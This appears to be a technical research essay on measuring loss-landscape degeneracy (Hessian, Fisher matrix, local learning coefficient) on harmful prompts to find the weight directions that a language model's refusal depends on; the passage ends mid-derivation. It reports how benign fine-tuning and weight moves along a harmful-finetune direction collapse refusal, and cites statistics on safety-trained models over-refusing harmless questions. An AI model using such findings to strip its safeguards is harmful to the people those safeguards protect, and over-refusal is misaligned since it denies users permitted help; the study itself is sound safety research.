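# Measuring loss-landscape degeneracy on harmful prompts to find the weights that safety behavior depends on

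## Refusal, weight changes and stiff directions

Loss-landscape degeneracy is how much a trained neural network's weights can vary without affecting how well the network fits a chosen set of data. In a large language model, most small weight changes barely affect performance on ordinary text, but a few badly damage it. Some changes that have little effect on ordinary text may still alter how the model answers harmful prompts, which are requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. Measuring degeneracy on harmful prompts alone is one possible way to find the weights that refusal depends on.

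### Weights, loss and directions

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a mid-sized model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. Training chooses the weights by lowering a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a dataset. Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights and $L_D(\theta)$ is the loss on a dataset $D$. The same $\theta$ has quite different losses on average data, the broad mix of text on which developers compute a model's overall loss, and on a few hundred harmful prompts with refusals as the target replies.

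A list of $n$ weights is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the loss is like a height above each point, which is why it is called a landscape. A direction in this space is a change to many weights in fixed proportions, for example one unit up for the first weight, half a unit down for the second, and so on through all eight billion. Moving a distance $a$ along a direction $d$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + a d$.

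### How a model comes to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text will often go along with a harmful prompt, and developers change this with further training. In supervised fine-tuning they pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, then lower the loss on both together. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum,

$$L(\theta)=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful }x}\ell(x,\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless }x}\ell(x,\text{answer}),$$

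where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the target reply and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful.

Preference training pairs each prompt with a better and a worse reply and raises the odds of the better one. When the better reply is a refusal, its source can matter. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), refusals written by people had low probability under the model, and training toward them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things. Training toward refusals that the model had generated itself had neither effect.

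The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe reply. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Judge}(\text{reply of model }\theta\text{ to }x)=\text{unsafe}\big],$$

where the judge is another language model and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

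The effect of safety training depends on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, using closely matched data and three different objectives. On StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful prompts that includes role-play and encoded versions, the base Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 65.5 percent. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 34.3 percent, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning to 6.7 percent, and a preference method called ORPO to 1.2 percent. All three methods also made the model decline more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, from 6 percent before training to between 34 and 60 percent afterwards, depending on the method.

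An attack success rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model. The same supervised Llama model scored 34.3 percent on StrongREJECT prompts and 47.8 percent on WildJailbreak prompts. The judge also counts each reply as either a success or a failure. If the model always gives its most probable reply, the probability of a refusal can therefore fall a long way before the reply changes and the rate moves. The loss on refusals rises as soon as that probability starts to fall.

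Refusal is only part of safety behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed that OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, declined a bluntly worded request about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance but fully answered a drier wording of the same request. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore used a training reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a harmless partial answer can get a higher reward than a flat refusal. Most studies of weights and safety still measure refusal, which is easier to recognize and to define as a target.

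### Stiff and sloppy directions

How far the weights can move before behavior changes depends on the direction. A loss with only two parameters is enough to show this:

$$L(u,v)=100u^2+0.01v^2.$$

The loss is lowest at $u=v=0$. If we allow it to rise by at most 0.01, $u$ can move by 0.01 and $v$ can move by 1, a hundred times as far. The values within this limit form a long, thin ellipse. Its short axis, $u$, is a stiff direction, meaning that a small change along it raises the loss quickly, and its long axis, $v$, is a sloppy direction.

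Real weights seldom line up with these axes. Suppose the network's weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, with $u=(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. Raising $w_1$ alone by 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the loss, but lowering $w_2$ by 0.1 at the same time reduces that increase to 0.0002. Asking which of the two weights matters makes no sense here, because only their combinations are stiff or sloppy.

The terms "stiff" and "sloppy" come from work on biochemical models. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) computed how much the simulated behavior of 17 published models changed as their parameters moved. The models covered processes such as circadian rhythm and cell division, and each had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In all but one, the curvature along the stiffest direction was more than a million times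 the curvature along the sloppiest, which makes the ellipsoid of near-equivalent settings over a thousand times as long as it is wide. The curvatures in between were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear gap between the important directions and the unimportant ones. The directions also tended to mix many parameters, as in the example with $w_1$ and $w_2$.

A sloppy model can still predict well. Brown and colleagues had earlier fitted a 48-parameter model of growth-factor signaling to 68 data points. Every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model gave precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The data had constrained the stiff parameter combinations, and the predictions depended mostly on those.

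### Hessian, KL divergence and Fisher matrix

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for weights $i$ and $j$ is

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L_D}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j},$$

and at a minimum a small change $\Delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are the axes of the ellipsoid, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its axis. For the two-parameter loss the eigenvalues are 200 and 0.02.

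*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a recurrent pattern in trained networks, with a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to write out, but its effect on any one direction can be estimated from two gradients, computed slightly forward and slightly back along that direction. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used this method and found isolated large eigenvalues in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model, it also found very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. That run was short, and the researchers did not know what data OpenAI had trained on. Even so, a model in use is not necessarily at a local minimum of the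 loss on whatever text a researcher chooses.

Granziol and Juarev also tested the common shortcut of computing curvature one layer at a time and ignoring the cross terms between layers. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error was about 94 percent as large as the curvature itself. A layer-by-layer search can therefore miss a stiff direction that spans several layers.

The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because it describes how fast the model's predictions change, whether for better or worse. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution $q$ has moved from a distribution $p$:

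$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two agree and large when $q$ gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The Fisher matrix on a dataset $D$ is

$$F_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],$$

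an average over the prompts in $D$ and over the replies that the model itself would give. For a small change $\Delta$, the average KL divergence between the old and the new predictions on $D$ is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F_D\Delta$.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this to safety by computing the Fisher matrix on the prompts that belong to the safety skill. They make the idealized assumption that the model starts out with exactly the desired replies, so the skill lost after a weight change equals the KL divergence on those prompts. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are equal at the optimum of a network that fits its data perfectly (*Optimization and variability can coexist*, 2025), but they can differ elsewhere. A practical variant, the empirical Fisher, replaces the model's own replies with recorded targets. Guo and colleagues use it with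 refusals as the targets, so their curvature depends on the chosen refusals as well as on the prompts.

The eigenvalues of either matrix depend on the units of the parameters. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, point out that a suitable change of parameters can turn the Fisher eigenvalues into any positive numbers. Comparing how one fixed weight change affects two datasets avoids this problem. If a small change moves predictions on harmful prompts a thousand times as far as predictions on average data, that ratio is the same in any units.

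### Stiffness depends on the data

This comparison is only useful if different data can give different stiff directions. The biochemical models are sloppy because their structure limits what they can produce. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels, so *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of their sloppiness in the data and the task. The paper's proofs cover linear models, but deep networks follow similar paths through training, which makes the explanation plausible for them too.

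More direct evidence comes from the 48-parameter signaling model. White and colleagues recount how Apgar and colleagues selected five simulated experiments from a pool of about 164,000. Each experiment alone left some parameter combinations undetermined, but those combinations differed between experiments. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, then added simulated experiments one at a time, choosing the most informative candidate each time. After six additions to the initial experiment, the uncertainty was below 10 percent in all 48 directions. The model stayed the same, but directions that had been sloppy on the first dataset were stiff on the enlarged one.

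The analogy with harmful prompts is imperfect because Hagen's team chose its experiments to make the sloppy directions stiff, whereas people collect harmful prompts for their content. Those prompts may not probe the weight combinations that produce a refusal.

### The puzzle

Users routinely fine-tune open-weight models for new tasks, and refusal can collapse even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In one test by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks on a Llama model from 6 to 75 percent. General ability usually declines less, though the difference varies. The same fine-tuning changed a Qwen model's score on a reading-comprehension test by no more than a point, but lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, by more than ten points.

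Springer and colleagues explain why this should be surprising. If refusal depends on $k$ stiff directions among $n$ weights, an update in a random direction has only about $k/n$ of its squared length along them. With a small $k$ and billions of weights, that fraction is close to zero. Fine-tuning updates are evidently not random with respect to refusal.

Some weight changes damage refusal but leave other abilities largely intact. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models' weights in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain distance. Moving the weights in a direction optimized to damage the model destroyed every ability almost immediately. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model for ten steps on harmful examples and then moved its weights along the resulting direction. Refusal collapsed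 quickly, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed little. All these benchmarks were scored pass or fail. When they scored by likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor, so an unchanged pass-or-fail score does not imply unchanged predictions.

One explanation is that a direction can be sloppy on average data and stiff for refusal. Let $100u^2+0.01v^2$ be the loss on average data, and let the loss on harmful prompts, with refusals as targets, rise by $100v^2$. If one text in a million is a harmful prompt, refusal contributes $0.0001v^2$ to the average, a hundredth of the total $v^2$ term. A step of 0.1 along $v$ then raises the average loss by only 0.0001, so the average loss would not identify $v$ as a direction to protect. The same step raises the loss on harmful prompts by 1, which cuts the probability of a typical refusal to about 37 percent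 of its former value.

Refusal could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning may move the weights far along a direction that is only moderately stiff, or a modest shift in probabilities may push many replies past the judge's threshold at once. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement on the harmful prompts themselves. To identify the directions refusal depends on, that measurement would have to find directions that are stiff on harmful prompts but sloppy on average data, since a change that garbles all text will garble refusals too. Moving the weights along these directions would also have to change whether the model refuses, not just how it words the refusal. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix describe curvature at a single point. The local learning coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss shrinks, and it still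 has meaning where the landscape is not shaped like a bowl.

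## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Watanabe's coefficient describes a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighborhood of a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it.

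### The volume law

Suppose the trained weights $\theta^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss $L$. For a tolerance $t$, let $V(t)$ be the volume of the weight settings $\theta$ in a small ball around $\theta^*$ for which $L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)<t$. As $t$ approaches zero,

$$V(t)\approx c\,t^{\lambda}\,(\log\tfrac1t)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant, $m$ is a positive integer and $\lambda$ is the LLC. In the simplest case $m=1$ and the logarithm drops out. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves. A lower $\lambda$ leaves more room near the minimum, which means more degeneracy.

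For the two-weight loss $u^2+v^2$, the settings within tolerance $t$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt t$. Its area is $\pi t$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is 1.

For $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings within tolerance form a strip of width $\sqrt{2t}$ across the ball. Its area is proportional to $t^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ even though both weights affect the loss.

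For the loss $u^2+v^4$, the loss near the minimum rises more slowly along $v$ than a parabola would. The region where the loss is below $t$ extends a distance $t^{1/2}$ along $u$ and $t^{1/4}$ along $v$, so its area is proportional to $t^{3/4}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac34$.

In sums like these, a direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to the LLC, a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the loss has ordinary curvature in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights. Products can be more degenerate than sums. Lau and colleagues give the example $u^2v^4$, for which $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Every entry of its Hessian is zero at the origin, so its curvature there is the same as that of a perfectly flat loss.

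However, the exponent does not depend on how steep the loss is. For the earlier example $100u^2+0.01v^2$, the ellipse of settings within tolerance $t$ has area $\pi t/\sqrt{100\times0.01}=\pi t$, the same as the disc for $u^2+v^2$. Both losses have an LLC of 1, even though only the first has a stiff direction and a sloppy one. The exact LLC therefore distinguishes directions in which the loss eventually rises from directions in which it never does, but not stiff directions from sloppy ones that still have a little curvature. Practical estimates can distinguish stiff from sloppy directions to some extent because they use a finite tolerance.

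### From a distribution over weights to an estimate

For most networks nobody can compute the LLC exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by drawing random weight settings near $\theta^*$ and averaging their loss. The draws come from a localized posterior, a probability distribution that favors settings with low loss that are close to the trained weights:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

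Here $n$ is the number of examples in the dataset and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution avoids high loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it pulls the draws back toward $\theta^*$. The estimate is the average loss rise of the draws, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\big).$$

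The volume law explains why this works. If $V(t)$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda}$, the volume of settings whose loss rise is close to $t$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies that volume by $e^{-n\beta t}$, so the loss rise of a random draw has a density proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$. This density has mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. This derivation requires the localization to be weak enough to leave the distribution almost unchanged, and the volume law to hold at loss rises of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$ as well as in the limit of zero.

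To produce the draws, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler starts at $\theta^*$. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves a little downhill, moves a little back toward $\theta^*$ and adds random noise:

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\big]+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon I),$$

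where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The loss climbs at first, because the sampler starts at the bottom of the valley, and then levels off. The researcher discards the climb, called the burn-in, and averages the loss over the remaining steps.

The estimate depends on several sampler settings, of which Lau and colleagues found the step size the most important. If the step size is too small, the sampler never reaches the typical loss of the distribution and the estimate comes out too low. A loss that is still rising at the end of a run, even slowly, can mean a serious underestimate. Too large a step size causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make it diverge. Strong localization can also make the estimate uninformative about the landscape, because the pull toward $\theta^*$ can outweigh the gradient of the loss.

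The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is $\beta=1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a million examples. Researchers working on language models use far smaller values of $n\beta$ because the sampler behaves better. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) report using $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$ for the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family of open models, which have published training checkpoints.

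### What an estimate counts

A quadratic loss shows what these settings do. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the result, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\tau=n\beta$ and $r=1/\sqrt\gamma$, so that $r$ is the typical distance a draw travels along a flat direction. Let $x_i$ be the displacement along the $i$-th eigenvector of the Hessian and $\mu_i$ the curvature there, so that the loss rise is $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_ix_i^2$. The localized posterior is then a separate bell curve for each direction, with variance

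$$\frac{1}{\tau\mu_i+1/r^2}=\frac{r^2}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}.$$

The average loss rise from direction $i$ is half its curvature times this variance. Multiplying by $\tau$ and adding up the directions gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}.$$

A direction with curvature far above $1/(\tau r^2)$ adds almost ½, a direction exactly at that threshold adds ¼, and a direction far below it adds almost nothing. Ji and colleagues point out that the total over all directions is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

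The LLC estimate depends on the scale $\tau r^2$, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that scale. In a landscape with three directions of curvature 100, 1 and 0.01, the directions contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005 at $\tau r^2=1$, which gives an estimate of 0.75. At $\tau r^2=10{,}000$, each direction contributes nearly ½ and the estimate is close to the exact LLC of 1.5.

Since $\tau r^2=n\beta/\gamma$, the threshold curvature is $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and we can use it to compare published settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used a very weak localization for transformers trained on regression problems, while *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used a strong one for Pythia models.

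| Study and model | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Threshold curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear networks with about 100 million weights | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 50,000 steps |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 8 chains of 4,000 steps |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 chains of 100 or 200 steps |
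| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 | 100 steps |

The models and losses differ, so a curvature of 10 may not mean the same thing in every row, but the thresholds still span more than six orders of magnitude. At the Pythia settings, a quadratic landscape would give an estimate close to half the number of quite stiff directions, plus small contributions from a great many others. This estimate may be more useful than the exact LLC for finding stiff directions, provided the threshold stays fixed across measurements.

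### Changing the units of the weights

The exact LLC stays the same if we describe the weights differently. Suppose a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse replaces $\theta$ by new parameters. Near the minimum it stretches or squeezes volumes by factors that lie between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume $\tilde V(t)$ therefore satisfies

$$c_1V(t)\le\tilde V(t)\le c_2V(t),$$

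and constant factors cannot alter the power of $t$. The smooth inverse matters here. Replacing $u$ by $s^3$ turns $u^2$ into $s^6$ and lowers the exponent from ½ to ⅙, but the inverse, a cube root, is not smooth at zero.

LLC estimates at a finite scale depend on the units of the weights, as eigenvalues do. For example, the loss $100u^2+0.01v^2$ is $u^2+v^2$ with $u$ measured in units ten times larger and $v$ in units ten times smaller. The exact LLC is 1 for both. But at $\tau r^2=1$, the quadratic formula gives 0.67 for $u^2+v^2$ and 0.51 for the rescaled version, because the localization term measures distance in the weights' units.

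In networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Lau and colleagues varied this number over eight orders of magnitude in small networks, and their estimate of the LLC stayed the same within sampling error. To get this result, they set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. Nobody knows the right adjustment in advance for an ordinary trained network, so the experiment supports the theory more than routine use of the estimator.

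### When the weights are not at a minimum

The volume law assumes that no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss than $\theta^*$. If one does, the sampler can move to lower loss and the estimate can come out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A smaller step size, a shorter run or a stronger pull toward $\theta^*$ can hide the problem, but the sampler may then explore too little.

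There is no clear way to check the assumption, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, which also extends the measure to chosen data and chosen components. They consider the assumption unlikely to hold in the middle of training, when researchers often want estimates. The large negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found in OpenAI's open-weight model suggest that it can fail for finished models too.

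Chen and Murfet suggest why the estimates look sensible anyway. They break the statistics of text down into patterns, which they call modes, and rank them by strength. Weak patterns hardly affect the gradient, so SGLD gives almost the same estimate on the real data as on a simplified version without them. A trained network may be at a minimum for the patterns it has learned even if it is not at a minimum for all of the text. Lowering the inverse temperature removes more of the weak patterns, so they call it a resolution dial. If they are right, an estimate on average data could easily miss something as rare as a harmful prompt.

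Their proof makes a strong assumption, that the largest curvature anywhere the sampler goes is less than $\gamma/n\beta$, which is 30 at their Pythia settings. They found no published curvature figures for large transformers, and the one measurement they cite is 150, for an image classifier with 270,000 weights. In the quadratic formula, the assumption means that every direction lies below the threshold and so adds less than ¼ to the estimate. The proof therefore covers only estimates in which localization outweighs the loss in every direction, and the explanation remains a conjecture for the rest.

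Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by replacing the error on recorded text with the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so the trained weights are an exact minimum on any data. The curvatures in the quadratic formula are then the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also uses KL divergence, but it estimates the volume at a fixed tolerance directly from a small number of samples, without a long SGLD run. KL divergence measures something slightly different from a loss with refusals as targets. A change that makes the model refuse more reliably would lower that loss, but it would raise the KL divergence just as a harmful change would.

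### Checking the estimates

Deep linear networks are one of the few cases where the exact learning coefficient is known. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficient for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's values in networks of up to about 100 million weights.

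In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) made the comparison stricter. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best-fitting weight settings, which is only a lower bound for a setting picked at random. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed settings whose LLC they could calculate, then ran five samplers on them. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight according to recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

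They also tried the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true values are unknown. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned version returned no estimate, while plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong one. No theorem guarantees that either sampler converges on landscapes like these. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and linear networks with more than one layer exceed that limit.

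Exact LLC values are not available for large language models, so Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates against how coarsely the weights can be rounded, which should also depend on the volume of the low-loss region. Storing weights at low precision means rounding each one to a grid. If the low-loss region is large, even a coarse grid will have a point inside it, so a model with a lower LLC should tolerate coarser rounding. They derive that, for a fixed loss tolerance, the number of bits needed per weight should grow in proportion to the LLC.

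One experiment used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. The quantity measured at each checkpoint was the smallest number of grid levels that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. This number was close to a linear function of the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 for each model. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

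The fit is less impressive than its $R^2$ suggests. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fitted lines, and both quantities generally rise as training proceeds. Any two measures that climb steadily together will correlate well, and the plot against training step looks much like the plot against the LLC. Other kinds of damage gave weaker results:

- When they replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model.
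- Noise in proportion to each weight's size mostly behaved as expected, while noise of a fixed size gave no simple pattern.
- Removing attention heads gave curves too ragged to compare with the LLC at all.

The absolute values are harder to defend. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list as a sign that the values are unrealistic. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at $n\beta=30$ means the draws' average loss was 3.3 above the trained model's, more than six times the tolerance in the rounding test. Ji and colleagues report that draws under standard localization move each weight by several times its own size. Wang and colleagues trust the order of estimates more than their values, and Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints only within a single model, using the same settings throughout.

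## Restricting the measurement to harmful prompts

An LLC estimate on average data provides little information about refusal if that data contains few harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues extended the measure to any dataset, including a set of harmful prompts. This data-restricted LLC, which they call the data-refined LLC, uses the same model and weights and changes only the loss.

### Definition and estimate

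Let $D$ be the chosen dataset and $V_D(t)$ the volume of the weight settings near $\theta^*$ for which $L_D(\theta)-L_D(\theta^*)<t$. The data-restricted LLC is

$$\lambda_D=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V_D(t/2)}{V_D(t)}.$$

This is the volume law in another form.

The estimator keeps its form, but SGLD follows gradients of the loss on the chosen data $D$, and the researcher then averages the loss on $D$ over the draws. If SGLD sampled using average data and the researcher averaged only the harmful-prompt loss, the result would measure how far that loss rises among weight settings that fit average data well. It would not be an LLC, and a single direction in weight space could add far more than ½ to it.

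Comparing two datasets also requires the same sampler settings for both. The theoretically recommended inverse temperature, $\beta=1/\log n$, gives $n\beta\approx72{,}000$ for a million examples but only about 80 for 500 harmful prompts. At a fixed $\gamma$, the threshold curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ would be 900 times higher for the harmful prompts, and the comparison would mostly reflect the difference in dataset size. Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting $\beta=30/n$, which keeps $n\beta$ at 30 for every dataset.

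### How averaging hides a rare behavior

In the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature $\mu$ adds $\tfrac12\,\tau r^2\mu/(1+\tau r^2\mu)$ to the estimate, where $\tau=n\beta$ and $r^2=1/\gamma$. Suppose that one example in 10,000 is a harmful prompt. Suppose also that some direction has $\tau r^2\mu=100$ on the harmful prompts and no curvature on anything else. Measured on harmful prompts alone, it adds

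$$\frac12\cdot\frac{100}{101}\approx0.495.$$

On average data its curvature is 10,000 times smaller, so $\tau r^2\mu=0.01$ and it adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx0.005.$$

A thousand directions of this kind would add about 495 to the restricted estimate and 5 to the average one. Published estimates for Pythia models reach the hundreds, so a contribution of 5 would be easy to miss.

Raising the inverse temperature 10,000-fold would restore the missing 0.49 per direction on average data, but it would also bring in many directions unrelated to refusal. Ji and colleagues computed the quadratic formula for every attention head and feed-forward block in Pythia-1B, using strings of brackets as input. The curvatures had no gap, and the estimate grew roughly as $(\tau r^2)^{0.6}$ between $\tau r^2=10^4$ and $10^6$, a total increase of about 16-fold.

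Chen and Murfet's resolution dial involves the same trade-off. In their decomposition of text, the strength of a rare two-token pattern is the square root of its probability, so a pattern with probability 0.0001 has strength 0.01.

Sampling error is a further problem. A run of 200 SGLD steps with 32 examples per batch uses 6,400 examples. If one in 10,000 examples contains a harmful prompt, the run has about a 53 percent chance of including none. It then cannot measure refusal at any temperature, whereas every example in a run on the restricted dataset contains a harmful prompt.

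### Why the exact value does not rise

For the exact LLC, under fairly mild conditions, restricting the data does not uncover constraints that the average LLC leaves out, although the dilution calculation seems to suggest that it does.

Let harmful prompts $H$ make up a fraction $p>0$ of the average data $A$, and let $R$ be the rest. Write $\Delta L$ for the rise in a loss above its value at $\theta^*$. Then

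$$\Delta L_A=p\,\Delta L_H+(1-p)\,\Delta L_R.$$

If the trained weights are a local minimum of the loss on $H$ and also of the loss on $R$, neither rise is negative nearby, and so $\Delta L_A\ge p\,\Delta L_H$. Any weight setting whose average loss rises by less than $t$ must then have a harmful-prompt loss that rises by less than $t/p$. In terms of volumes,

$$V_A(t)\le V_H(t/p).$$

Since $p$ is a constant, replacing $t$ by $t/p$ multiplies $V_H$ by a roughly constant factor and leaves its exponent alone. The average volume therefore shrinks at least as fast as the harmful-prompt volume, which means

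$$\lambda_H\le\lambda_A.$$

This is a case of the general rule that if one nonnegative analytic function is nowhere larger than another, its learning coefficient is no larger either. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves this rule. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) credits it to Watanabe's book, along with a rule for sums. By the rule for sums, if harmful prompts constrained one set of weights and all other text constrained a separate set, the average LLC would be the sum of the two restricted LLCs.

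In the dilution example, the direction adds ½ to both exact values, even if only one example in a billion is harmful.

The condition on the rest of the data is easy to overlook. Suppose harmful prompts make up half the data, and moving $w$ away from 0 raises their loss by $w^2$ and changes the loss on the rest by $-w^2+2w^4$. The average loss then rises by $w^4$, so $w=0$ minimizes both the average loss and the harmful-prompt loss, but the average LLC is ¼ and the restricted one is ½. Training on a mixture could well end in a similar compromise, where a small change to the weights would raise the loss on harmful prompts and lower it on the other text.

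The average must also include the harmful prompts with the same target replies. A broad sample of web text may contain no conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In that case $p=0$, and the inequality puts no limit on the restricted LLC.

When the conditions do hold, the benefit of restriction comes entirely from finite scale and finite samples. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ instead of in the limit of zero:

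$$\lambda(\epsilon)=\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

The example loss $c^2w^2+w^4$, with a very small $c$, fits the case of rare harmful prompts well. If the loss on harmful prompts rises by $w^2$, the loss on other text rises by $w^4$, and one example in 10,000 is harmful, then the average loss rises by about $0.0001w^2+w^4$.

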